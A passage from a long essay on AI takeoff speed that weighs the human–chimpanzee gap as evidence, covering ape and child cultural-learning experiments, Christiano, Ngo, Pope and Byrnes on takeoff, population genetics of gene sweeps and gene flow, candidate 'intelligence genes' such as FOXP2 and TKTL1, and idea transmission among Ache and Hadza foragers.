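He first replied that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since AIs could transfer whole skills from mind to mind and make thousands of copies of an Einstein. He also argued that if speech had already brought most of the benefit, the printing press should have made little difference, yet the gains that followed it seem to have been larger than those from speech or writing. Finally, he argued that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, so humans clearly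 cannot yet think about everything thinkable. He himself raised the best objection to his first reply, which is that going from no sharing to 1% might multiply a civilisation's results by more than going from 1% to 99%, though nobody has a way to measure this.

The cultural account better explains the timing, but Yudkowsky's account better explains why chimpanzees can't take part in human culture. He suggested that even if a machine could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. Humans probably needed both a different brain and many other people to learn from. If so, there may be no correct way to say how much each contributed.

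The two explanations still suggest different kinds of takeoff. If humans pulled ahead mainly because of better brain architecture, an AI project could discover a better architecture in private, and rivals might study its products for years without learning how they worked. If humans pulled ahead mainly because of accumulated knowledge, a project that isolates itself loses its main source of progress, which was Hanson's point about Engelbart's team. But a company with enough computers could run millions of AIs that learn from one another, which would give it a culture of its own to draw on.

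### Apes and children take the same tests

Two experiments tested apes and young children on the same tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, asked whether people are cleverer than apes in general or mainly better at learning from others. They tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. All of them did the same sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, judging quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do.

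On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape got between 33% and 36%. Chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and at using the stick. Herrmann and colleagues took the results as evidence that humans have special skills for learning from their group, because if a bigger brain improved every kind of thinking, the children should have been ahead on both sets of tasks.

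That is a fair reading for two-year-olds. Adults can do many physical tasks that chimpanzees can't, and this experiment doesn't show whether that comes from years of instruction or from a brain that is still maturing at two and a half. The apes were also at a disadvantage on the social half of the test because the person pointing and demonstrating was human. A child might do worse if a chimpanzee ran the test.

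The second experiment tested for accumulation directly. Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), built a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The apes and monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got bigger and better stickers. Groups worked on the box together, so each member could learn from the others.

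| Group | Number tested | Time with the box | Got as far as stage two | Reached stage three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged three and four | 35, in eight groups | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees with no trained demonstrator | 33, in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 22 one year and 18 the next, in one group | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four more groups of chimpanzees, the experimenters taught one female to solve all three stages and let the others watch her, but this made little difference. Some of the chimpanzees poked stalks through the smelling holes, in all 29 cases to get the best food available, so they weren't failing because they didn't want the food.

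The children often helped each other. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions when one child told another what to do, and 215 when a child gave away a sticker. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily give food to another. All fifteen children who reached the last stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied what they saw. Seven of the eight who didn't solve the first stage had no such support. The experimenters also looked for signs that theft, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with the first reward was holding the apes back, and found none.

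The experiment's weakness is that it didn't test children on their own. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* objects that without this comparison, the experiment can't rule out that children could solve the box without culture. A later paper co-authored by Dean, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, reports that test, and some children reached the last stage alone. The original results still show a large difference between the species, but they no longer show that teaching and sharing produced it. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* also discusses whether teaching made culture accumulate or people became good teachers because they had an accumulating culture to pass on, and tests on living children can't settle which came first.

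Other studies suggest that chimpanzees can improve on a method but seldom do. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a token out of a box and then watched a high-ranking female do it more efficiently. Only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that could watch a knowledgeable companion switched, and most of these later combined parts of what they had learned. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* tested 167 American children aged three to five with the same kind of box, and most adopted the better method.

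Wild chimpanzees may have a little cumulative culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports that the primatologist Christophe Boesch argued from more than thirty years of fieldwork that chimpanzees' techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and fishing for termites have built up in steps. Nobody saw these steps happen, so he inferred them from differences between sites. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner said that cumulative culture in other species must be extremely rare if it exists, but that the puzzle-box results don't show chimpanzees have none.

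If Boesch and Horner are right, humans greatly improved an ability that apes have in a weak form, rather than acquiring a wholly new one. As in the copying equation, a modest change in the mind may have been enough. These experiments favour social learning over general cleverness, at least in small children. They don't show how many genes were involved, so a forecaster can't use them to determine whether the improvement took one change or many.

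### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano disputes the sixth step of the inference. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" he argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans powerful, such as designing tools, doing science and building up knowledge. Those abilities were enormously valuable to humans as a group, but an individual who passes on a good idea has few extra children as a result, and natural selection doesn't favor a trait for its benefits to distant descendants. So simple changes that would have made apes much better at accumulating culture may have gone unused for millions of years, and when they evolved in hominins, progress looked sudden. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout, so they should adopt each small improvement as it becomes available, leaving no sudden jump for anyone to make.

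Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that this requires that evolution missed something simple and that AI developers are not about to do the same. He gave the first condition a probability of 50% and the second 30%. If the two are independent, the argument has a 15% chance of being sound. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he didn't have much faith in his way of breaking down the question.

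On the first point, he considered three reasons why other animals lack much culture and gave each a probability. Culture may suddenly become worthwhile once a species has good enough memory and social skills to copy accurately (40%). It may have been worthwhile all along, but selection failed to favour it because language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and speakers can lie (45%). Or the skills needed for culture may be complicated and depend on many earlier ones (15%). Only the second reason supports Christiano's argument. Ngo saw a problem with that reason, since animals have evolved many other behaviours that benefit their relatives, and language could have started the same way.

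Ngo's example for the second point was the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. He doubted that anyone who had never seen a species learn by culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. If an idea helps more on faster computers, the longer researchers overlook it, the bigger the jump when somebody finds it.

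Another researcher, Rohin Shah, answered that Ngo had misdescribed what evolution did. A physics student who takes up abstract algebra in her third year may improve at it very quickly, but it would be odd to say that she had been overlooking algebra until then, because she was studying physics. Similarly, evolution was selecting for offspring. Developers don't need to be brilliant to do better than evolution, as long as they keep testing whether their systems are useful.

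The disagreement is about what would happen if someone could breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seemed closest to building a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would get there by fairly even steps. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would still make a sudden leap.

Shah's argument about evolution is stronger than Ngo's. Ngo's warning about developers still holds, though, because people who know exactly what they want can still spend years pursuing the wrong approach. A local takeoff requires an oversight of this kind, in which everyone misses a simple idea until one team finds it. That team must also keep the idea secret. But when neural networks came back into favour, the researchers responsible published their results, and the rest of the field copied them.

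### Lessons that died with the learner

Quintin Pope, who works on machine learning, thinks the human jump has a more specific cause that AI training lacks. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* he compares how a species learns through evolution, one generation at a time, with how each animal learns during its life. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, which adds up to about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step.

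Pope estimates that if humans then find a way to pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Individual brains may have improved smoothly all along, but the improvements had little lasting effect until people could pass on what they learned. Pope argues that the end of this bottleneck explains the whole jump.

AI developers put most of their computing into training one large model, and each new model uses several times as much as the last, so they don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every one they keep. If every model took four times as much computing as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used a third as much as the newest. Even if the newest model inherited everything they had learned, the gain would be equivalent to only a third more computing, which is tiny compared with what humans gained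 from culture.

Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AIs might take over AI research or collect their own data much faster than people can. He expects either to be less abrupt than what happened to humans, and he thinks forecasters should study those processes directly instead of drawing on evolution.

Pope's explanation has a gap on the AI side. A model may work out something useful in one conversation and have no trace of it in the next, unless its developer saves the record and trains on it. This is a smaller version of the loss that occurs when an animal dies without passing on what it learned. How much is lost this way is an empirical question that Pope's comparison of training runs doesn't answer. If the loss is large, the first developer to prevent it might make a considerable jump. But anyone who could talk was able to use the human way of learning from others, whereas a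 developer can keep the pooled experience of its models private.

### A simple core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a version of the old local scenario, including the brain in a box in a basement. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain contains and large language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building it have to fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet with the same brain design, unmodified, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which was useful on the African savannah.

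Yudkowsky called human intelligence the icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence. He would be astonished if engineers who had taken eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. If that did happen, he could think of only one explanation, that they had matched what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like its mind, much as chess programs play chess. Byrnes makes roughly that complaint about language models. He thinks they get their abilities mainly by imitating human text, and that engineers make up for the missing core of intelligence with enormous amounts of computing and labour.

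His forecasts follow from this. Training a system with the right algorithm to human level might take a thousand times less computing than developers used for language models in 2022. Going from a system that seems irrelevant to one that outthinks people in nearly every field might take between zero and thirty person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. He puts the calendar time at two years at most. None of this depends on AIs improving themselves, because most of the gain in ability would come from the core algorithm. Whoever had the first such system would probably be able to crush all competition.

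Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier, but he offers some exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He believes language models will never get there, but he declines to argue for this in that essay, saying only that everyone will find out quite soon.

In a long reply to the essay, a commenter disputes his timetable. Language models also have a simple core, which a thirty-page guide could explain, but researchers still needed many years to turn the idea into useful systems. The commenter argues that the first version of any new method is likely to be inefficient. Long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone else will probably use a huge cluster of machines to get a worse version working, perhaps combined with a language model, and everyone will see it coming.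 Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled to far beyond any human.

Byrnes had asked what could slow progress once the core is known, since not every ingredient can be the bottleneck. The reply is that the need to improve efficiency could. If the first working version is a thousand times less efficient than a brain, someone has to make it a thousand times more efficient to match one, and Byrnes gives little reason to think that would be quick.

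Byrnes's account also gives reasons to doubt that there would be a single winner. He says that the researchers most likely to find the new method are working on small models and publishing what they learn, and that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. If so, the discovery will have leaked before anyone gains a useful lead. A single winner could still emerge if the last stretch of development were extremely quick, as Byrnes expects. But the whole case for a local takeoff then depends on his estimate that this stretch will take thirty person-years or less, and the human cortex is no evidence for that number. The cortex shows that a better learning algorithm exists than any now known, but evolution took millions of years to adjust it, and no one knows how many of those adjustments an engineer could skip.

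### A single case, seen by the winners

All of these arguments rest on one event. *Homo sapiens* is the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, so we can't know how often a primate with a slightly better brain takes over its planet, or how long the next one would have taken to appear. The chimpanzee lineage had the same ancestors and the same six or seven million years, but it produced no such civilisation. The necessary change may have been rare, or natural selection may never have favoured it in the forest, and one success and one failure are too few to tell which.

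The one known case of intelligence evolving is also a biased sample. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe it, so people would find that it had evolved on their own planet whether this was likely or happened only once in a billion galaxies. Yudkowsky used work by Shulman and Bostrom, and an earlier result of Hanson's, to ask how much this bias undermines the evidence from evolution.

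His illustration is a crowd of lockpickers, each with five locks to open in five hours. Every lock takes ten hours or more on average, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, each lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is. Yudkowsky explains this with two locks. Suppose the time needed for lock A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 hours, and for lock B anything from 0 to 20. Among people who opened both in a total of two hours, those who spent an hour and a half on A and half an hour on B are just as common as those who did the reverse. A is ten times harder, but that makes both combinations rarer by the same amount, so fewer people succeed but those who do divide their time in the same way.

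If some steps of evolution were so hard that most planets never pass them, the hard steps a planet did pass should be scattered through its history with long gaps between them. If life on Earth had passed five such steps in 4.5 billion years, the chance that any particular one took four million years or less would be about 0.4%. Yudkowsky therefore thought that the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* happened too fast to have been a hard step. The whole evolution of humans from a mouse-like ancestor, which he put at fifty million years, could just about contain one, with a chance of around 5% on the same assumptions. The origin of life or of many-celled organisms is a better candidate.

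The short interval makes it unlikely that the human brain needed fifty lucky mutations at once, a freak event that people would see only because they are its product. The last stretch from apes to humans was therefore probably about as easy for evolution as it looks. Yudkowsky concluded little from this about engineers, who can easily make some things that are nearly impossible for evolution, such as a freely turning wheel. He also thought arguments of this kind gave little detailed guidance about AI.

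If the step from ape to human intelligence was easy, that strengthens the case for a fast takeoff but weakens the case for a local one, in which a single project wins. Evolution took that step without foresight in a few million years once the ape brain was in place, so the equivalent step in AI may not need a unique genius. Several AI teams with the same starting point and goal could take it at about the same time.

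The closest competitors of early *Homo sapiens* were other hominins, not chimpanzees. Some of these hominins had brains as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, but all of them are now extinct. That leaves chimpanzees as the nearest living comparison, although their lineage had already been separate from ours for millions of years. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is therefore a poor guide to how far a leading AI company would be ahead of its closest competitor.

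## Why a useful gene does not stay in one tribe

People from two rival tribes can have children together, unlike humans and chimpanzees. Suppose a girl is born with a mutation that makes her slightly better at learning. For her tribe to get ahead and stay ahead, the mutation has to survive, become common in her tribe, and stay out of neighbouring tribes while it spreads. Population geneticists can estimate the timescale of each, and a tribe probably doesn't last long enough for all three.

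### From one copy to a whole population

Geneticists write a variant's advantage as s. If s is 1%, carriers raise 101 children to adulthood for every 100 raised by the same number of non-carriers. With an advantage this small, a new variant's survival depends mostly on luck at first. The first carrier might die young, or all her children might inherit her other copy of the gene. If family sizes vary at random, about 36% of such variants disappear within a generation. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that the chance of lasting survival is only about 2s, so when s is 1%, about 98 of every 100 such mutations vanish.

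A variant that survives still has to spread. A selective sweep is the rise of a favoured variant until nearly everyone in a population carries it, and it takes roughly

(2/s)·ln(2N) generations,

where N is the number of breeding adults and 2N the number of gene copies they carry. For 10,000 adults and an advantage of 1%, that is 200 × 9.9, or about 2,000 generations. At 25 years each they take 50,000 years, and at the 28 years that some geneticists prefer they take 55,000. The variant needs about half of that time just to get from one copy to half of all copies. Yudkowsky uses N instead of 2N in his version of the formula, which here gives about 1,840 generations, so the choice hardly matters.

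| Advantage (s) | Chance that a new copy survives | Sweep through 10,000 adults | Speed across country, per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 500,000 years | 1.3 km |
| 1% | 2% | 50,000 years | 4 km |
| 3% | 6% | 17,000 years | 7 km |
| 10% | About 18% | 5,000 years | 13 km |

A sweep through a single tribe is only slightly faster, even though the tribe is smaller. With 500 adults and an advantage of 1%, the sweep takes about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years. Nobody knows how long prehistoric tribes lasted as separate groups. Languages are a rough guide, since the members of a tribe share one, and Latin turned into French, Spanish and Romanian in well under two thousand years.

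Suppose a tribe lasts 2,000 years, or 80 generations. One copy of the variant leaves 2.2 copies on average over that time, but about 96% of the time it leaves none. In the remaining cases it leaves around 60, which is 6% of all copies of the gene in a tribe of 500 adults. Even then, the tribe would be barely cleverer on average than its neighbors.

### What marriage does to a lead

Gene flow is the movement of genes between populations through interbreeding. Suppose the variant has become common in the first tribe, and marriage brings one copy to a neighbouring tribe each generation. Each arriving copy has the same 2% chance of lasting, so one establishes itself after about 50 generations on average, or 1,250 years. That is short compared with the time the variant takes to spread through the first tribe.

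In 1937 the geneticist Ronald Fisher described how a favoured variant spreads across a continent as a wave. The wave advances σ·√(2s) per generation, where σ measures how far people typically settle from where their parents were born and s is the variant's selective advantage. With σ at 30 km and s at 1%, it moves about 4 km a generation, so it would cross a territory 100 km wide in 600 years and travel 1,000 km in about 6,000. This is slow, but the variant spreads through marriage between neighbours, without anyone having to conquer others or travel far.

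The same arithmetic shows how much marriage it takes to stop a lead from growing. Take two tribes of equal size, and let m be the share of adults in each who were born in the other. If the variant's frequencies in the two tribes are p and q, the gap between them changes each generation by

(p − q) × [s·(1 − p − q) − 2m].

The part in square brackets is at most s − 2m, so if 2m is larger than s, the gap can only shrink. If s is 1%, one adult in 200 coming from the other tribe is enough, which means three people in a tribe of 500 adults. The condition is similar for two AI projects, where a lead keeps growing only if it reinforces itself faster than ideas leak to the other project.

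If the tribes had been isolated until everyone in one carried the variant and nobody in the other did, that amount of intermarriage would halve the gap within 70 generations. If 5% of adults married into the other tribe, it would take seven. The formula leaves out chance, which matters in small tribes. It also assumes that the second tribe survives. A tribe that drove out its neighbours could keep an advantage to itself, and only fossils and ancient DNA can show whether that happened.

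For humans and chimpanzees m is zero, so the human lead could grow for millions of years, even though each improvement spread very slowly.

### Sex breaks up the machinery

In a 2008 post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky argued that sexual reproduction prevents a tribe from being the first to have a whole set of gene variants that work together. For example, if ten variants together produced a much better brain, a tribe that had all ten before anyone else could gain more than a 1% advantage.

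Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so reproduction keeps splitting up sets of variants. Yudkowsky's example is an adaptation that needs six genes, each at a frequency of 10%. The chance of getting all six is one in a million, so selection can rarely favour the complete set. Even if half the people in a tribe carry each of ten genes, and carrying one doesn't make carrying another more likely, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. Someone with a single copy of each, all on different chromosomes, would pass the full set to only one child in 1,024.

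Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve piece by piece. A gene that is useful by itself must spread before a second gene that depends on it offers much advantage. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, gives a numerical example. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage to people who also have gene A, and none to anyone else. While only 1% of people have A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of lasting is 0.1%. Once everybody has A, that chance rises to about 10%. By the time dozens of genes work together, nearly everyone in the species has nearly all of them.

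*On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) used this argument to explain how people can all have different genes and still share one human nature. Yudkowsky applied it to Einstein, who he thought must have had almost the same brain design as anyone else. Einstein may have been lucky enough to have a dozen fairly common gene variants that worked well together, but each of his children would have inherited only about half of them. A combination like this starts to break up in the next generation, long before it could make a tribe dominant.

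Readers of the post found exceptions. One pointed out that A need not be nearly universal. If 20% of people have A and B does no harm without it, B still has a fifth of its full advantage, or 1% in the example above. Yudkowsky's later wording, that A must be universal or at least prevalent, allows for this. Another exception is that neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, and some butterflies inherit whole alternative wing patterns as a block. Selection can also keep several versions of a gene in circulation, as with blood groups, because a version that protects against disease may be most useful while it is rare.

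So Yudkowsky's claim that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal" is too strong. But the exceptions give a tribe little advantage. A block of linked genes can spread to the next tribe through intermarriage as easily as a single gene can, and a variant that is useful only because it is rare will never make a whole tribe better.

Piecemeal evolution is slow, but each finished sweep gives a species something to build on in the next. The roughly 260,000 generations since the split with chimpanzees were enough for about 130 consecutive sweeps of 2,000 generations each, and many more if several ran at once. Yudkowsky thinks that because new genes had to wait for earlier ones, there was time to improve the existing brain design but not to build a new organ. In his view, this explains why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection for intelligence became intense.

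A large population also has an advantage over a small one because more births mean more mutations. The Simons Foundation's profile *Daniel Weissman* credits Weissman with showing that adaptations of many interdependent parts arise most often in large populations. It adds that the rate at which sex reshuffles genes limits how fast a population can adapt. Reshuffling breaks up one tribe's good combination, but it can also bring together useful variants from tribes that never met. A tribe that refused to marry outsiders would keep its own variants but miss those that arose in other tribes.

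These limits would not apply to an engineer. When a reader asked whether the rule also applied to ideas, Yudkowsky answered that people can make many coordinated changes to a design at once. An AI developer can put ten interdependent improvements into one model and copy it whole. The developer could then protect a complicated advantage by keeping it secret, which no tribe could do because humans reproduce sexually.

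### A famous gene for language

Researchers have also looked for real genes that improved human thinking. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a single mutation about 50,000 years ago made modern human behaviour possible. For a time the best candidate was FOXP2, a gene that helps control the activity of other genes in the developing brain. People with one broken copy have serious trouble with speech and language, and the human protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two places.

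Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported in 2002 that a version of the gene FOXP2 had swept through *Homo sapiens* within the last 200,000 years. A sweep carries the surrounding DNA along with the favoured variant, so afterwards people are unusually alike in that stretch, and most of the differences between them are new and rare. They found this pattern in three sections of the gene from 20 people. But in 2007 other researchers found both of the changes that distinguish the human version in Neanderthals, whose line had separated from ours several hundred thousand years earlier. A sweep confined to recent *Homo sapiens* can't explain why Neanderthals had the same changes.

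Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, repeated the test with 53 complete genomes from around the world and a second, larger collection. They used Tajima's D, a statistic that falls below zero when a stretch of DNA has more rare variants than its overall diversity would predict. When they pooled everyone in a sample that was about three-quarters non-African, like the original one, FOXP2 scored −1.3, among the lowest 5% of comparable stretches. When they tested Africans and non-Africans separately, it scored about −0.6 and −0.7, both ordinary values.

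The original signal probably came from the mix of people in the sample. The ancestors of non-Africans were once few and then multiplied, which left non-Africans genetically similar to one another. Adding a few Africans, who are more diverse, brings in many variants that are rare in the combined sample, a pattern that a sweep can also produce. Atkinson and colleagues also tested for selection more than 200,000 years ago, but the result was inconclusive, so an ancient sweep remains possible.

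They also examined a nearby variant that other researchers proposed in 2013 as the real target. In a small sample of ǂKhomani San people in South Africa, 43% of copies had the older version. The San have full human language, so the newer version can't be necessary for it.

FOXP2 does matter for speech. When researchers gave mice the two human changes, the animals learned differently and their brain cells formed different connections, according to *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language*. But a review called *FOXP2* notes that one of the two changes also evolved independently in some carnivores and bats, so that change can't produce language by itself. The gene's common variants also don't seem to make some people better at language than others. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences in Language Development* tested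 13 of them in 812 people and found no link.

### Two genes for brain size

In 2005, researchers at the University of Chicago made similar claims about microcephalin and ASPM. Damage to either gene can cause microcephaly, in which the brain grows to a fraction of its usual size. The researchers reported that a new version of microcephalin had appeared about 37,000 years ago and now made up 70% of copies worldwide. They dated a new version of ASPM to only 5,800 years ago. To spread from one copy to half of all copies among 10,000 adults in that time, a variant would need a very large advantage, about 4%.

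Some people connected the dates with the spread of symbolic art in Europe and the first cities in the Near East. The new version of microcephalin was also more common in Eurasia than in Africa, so people could easily take the claim as evidence about the intelligence of living populations. Nobody had yet shown that either variant affected intelligence.

Rushton, Vernon and Bons (2007) tested directly whether the variants were linked to general mental ability, head size or altruism, and found no link. J. Philippe Rushton was notorious for arguing that races differ in inherited intelligence, a view most scientists in the field reject, so he would have had strong reason to report a positive result.

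The evidence for selection also weakened. The review *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)* points out that population growth and geographic spread could have produced the same patterns. A variant that happens to be at the edge of an expanding population can become common simply because its carriers' descendants fill new territory.

*Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation and from a De Novo Mutation* (2012) revisited ASPM and estimated an 87% chance that selection had favoured an older variant already present in the population. It gave a 13% chance of no selection and almost no chance of a sweep starting from one new mutation. It estimated that the mutation arose about 97,000 years ago and that selection began about 17,000 years ago, though either date could be off by tens of thousands of years. If those dates are right, the variant existed for some 80,000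 years before it became useful, which gave it plenty of time to pass between tribes.

*Genes, Cognition, and Communication* uses microcephalin to warn against inferring a gene's normal function from what happens when it breaks. Cutting a car's fuel line stops the car, but a different fuel line won't necessarily make it faster. ASPM's history is also hard to explain by human brain evolution alone. *Accelerated Evolution of the ASPM Gene Controlling Brain Size Begins Prior to Human Brain Expansion* found that the gene began changing quickly in African apes several million years before hominin brains expanded, and that it also changed especially fast in gorillas.

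### The carriers of an older gene

The most recent candidate is TKTL1, a gene in which nearly all living people have a small change that Neanderthals lacked. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the two versions in animals and in brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish. The modern version led to many more of the cells that make neurons. The researchers suggested that it helped enlarge the frontal lobe, the part of the brain most involved in planning.

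A published comment soon pointed out that some living people carry the older version. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, found 62 such carriers among about 450,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a health research project. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and their frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people with the modern version. The gene is on the X chromosome, and men have only one X, so a man with the older version has no modern copy to make up for it. Molz and colleagues examined the education of nine such men, and four had a college or university degree.

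These numbers are far too small to rule out a modest effect, and a developing brain might compensate for the difference. But the large effect suggested by the 2022 experiments now looks unlikely in adults. The same research undermined the idea of a short list of genes that every modern human has and every Neanderthal lacked. Molz and colleagues looked at 37 places in the genome where researchers had thought the modern version was universal, and found living carriers of the older version at 17 of them.

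### Many genes changing slightly

The search for single genes may have failed because classic sweeps, in which one new mutation spreads through the whole population, were unusual. In 2011 Ryan Hernandez and colleagues searched 179 human genomes for the loss of variation that a sweep leaves behind. The loss was no greater around changes that alter a protein than around changes that don't. They concluded that classic sweeps were rare over the past 250,000 years.

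Selection can also work on hundreds or thousands of variants at once, making each slightly more or less common. Because the variants are already there, a population doesn't have to wait for a useful new mutation. This kind of selection is hard to detect. Several teams reported in the 2010s that it had made northern Europeans taller, but in 2019 two groups repeated the analysis with better data and most of the evidence disappeared. The earlier teams had mistaken small differences in ancestry for the effects of genes on height.

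Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence because researchers can track variants becoming more common over time. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues used DNA from 8,433 people who had lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. They reported 347 places in the genome where selection had probably acted, many of them linked to disease or diet. They also found that variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income had become more common.

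Household incomes and intelligence tests did not exist 8,000 years ago, and the researchers said it was unclear what selection had favoured. The same variants might have affected health, or the age at which people had children. Changes within western Eurasia also cannot show whether one living population is cleverer than another. Geneticists can show that a variant spread, and sometimes how fast, but they need other evidence to show how it affected thinking. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread quickly among several herding peoples, but nobody supposes it made them better at reasoning.

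Selection on many genes is still a tribe's best chance of getting ahead, because it could raise average ability within a few dozen generations. Suppose it raises some inherited ability by 0.02 standard deviations a generation in one tribe and not at all in its neighbours. If the tribe were completely isolated, it would be one standard deviation ahead after 50 generations. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ, and for men's height it is about seven centimetres.

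If a tenth of each generation marry in from outside, the tribe's lead levels off at around 0.2 standard deviations, which for height is less than a centimetre and a half. If only one in a hundred do, the lead could eventually reach about two standard deviations, but getting near that would take well over a hundred generations of almost closed marriage. Selection would also have to keep acting in the same direction for 2,500 years or more while the tribe's neighbours faced nothing similar, and nobody has found a tribe with such a history.

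## How ideas spread between hunter-gatherer bands

Unlike a gene, a better way to fix a point to an arrow can spread to anyone who watches the hunter who found it. How long his band keeps its advantage depends on who gets to watch him. Anthropologists have studied this question among people who live by hunting and gathering, or did until recently.

Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, analysed who lived with whom in 32 such societies, covering 5,067 people. The average person lived in a band with about 28 adults, most of them genetically unrelated. In other primates, one sex usually moves to a new group at puberty, but in these societies either sons or daughters might leave their parents' band, and grown-up brothers and sisters often lived together in the same one. According to *Anthropologists link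 human uniqueness to hunter-gatherer group structure* (2011), a university press release, this arrangement reduces the hostility between groups that is common among other apes. A band like this would struggle to keep a technique to itself, because people who know it can move to another band and still be welcome when they visit their old one.

### A year among the Ache and the Hadza

*Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (Hill, Wood and colleagues, 2014) uses interviews to estimate how often people from different bands learn from one another, which census records don't show. The interviews covered the northern Ache of Paraguay, about 560 people in some 20 bands who lived in the forest until the 1970s, and the eastern Hadza of Tanzania, about 950 people in 49 bands who still forage on foot with bows and digging sticks. The researchers chose 1,201 pairs of adults of the same sex and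 asked one member of each pair what they had ever done with the other. From the answers, they estimated how likely each kind of contact was in a single year.

| Contact with a given adult of the same sex | Ache, chance per year | Hadza, chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke with them | 22% | 12% |
| Slept in the same camp | 29% | 6% |
| Received meat from them | 22% | 5% |
| Watched them make a tool | 28% | 9% |
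| Heard news from them | 5% | 9% |

These rates are high enough to spread a technique quickly. There were about 170 Ache men, so in one year some 47 of them would watch any given man make a tool. Suppose one man invents a better arrow, and watching someone who knows the method gives a man a one in ten chance of learning it. If meetings are random, about two-thirds of the men will know the method after three years and nearly all of them after four. By comparison, the lucky gene in the earlier example needed 2,000 years to reach 6% of the copies in a tribe of 500 adults.

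Over a lifetime, an Ache man could expect to watch about 300 other men make tools, and a Hadza man nearly 400. A male chimpanzee in a typical community meets only about 21 other adult males in his life. Frequent visiting explains part of the difference, and longer lives explain much of the rest. Two Ache or Hadza who reach adulthood together will both be alive for another 27 years on average, compared with six years for two male chimpanzees.

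Ritual ties increased contact more than kinship did. Among the Ache, whoever cuts a baby's umbilical cord or washes the newborn has a named, lifelong relationship with that child, and each owes the other support. Ache bands also met every year for ritual club fights, which gave people from different bands a chance to learn from each other. Hill and colleagues give these fights as one reason the Ache had more contact than the Hadza.

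The Ache were remembering events from about forty years earlier. Previous checks had found their memories of that period reliable for things like births, marriages and who camped with whom, but those are easier to remember than whether a particular man once carved a bow in front of you. A more important limit is that all of this contact was within a tribe. Both peoples had hostile neighbours and no long-distance trade. The interviews make it hard to believe that one Ache band could have kept a better arrow from the other bands, but they don't show how long the Ache could have kept it from other tribes.

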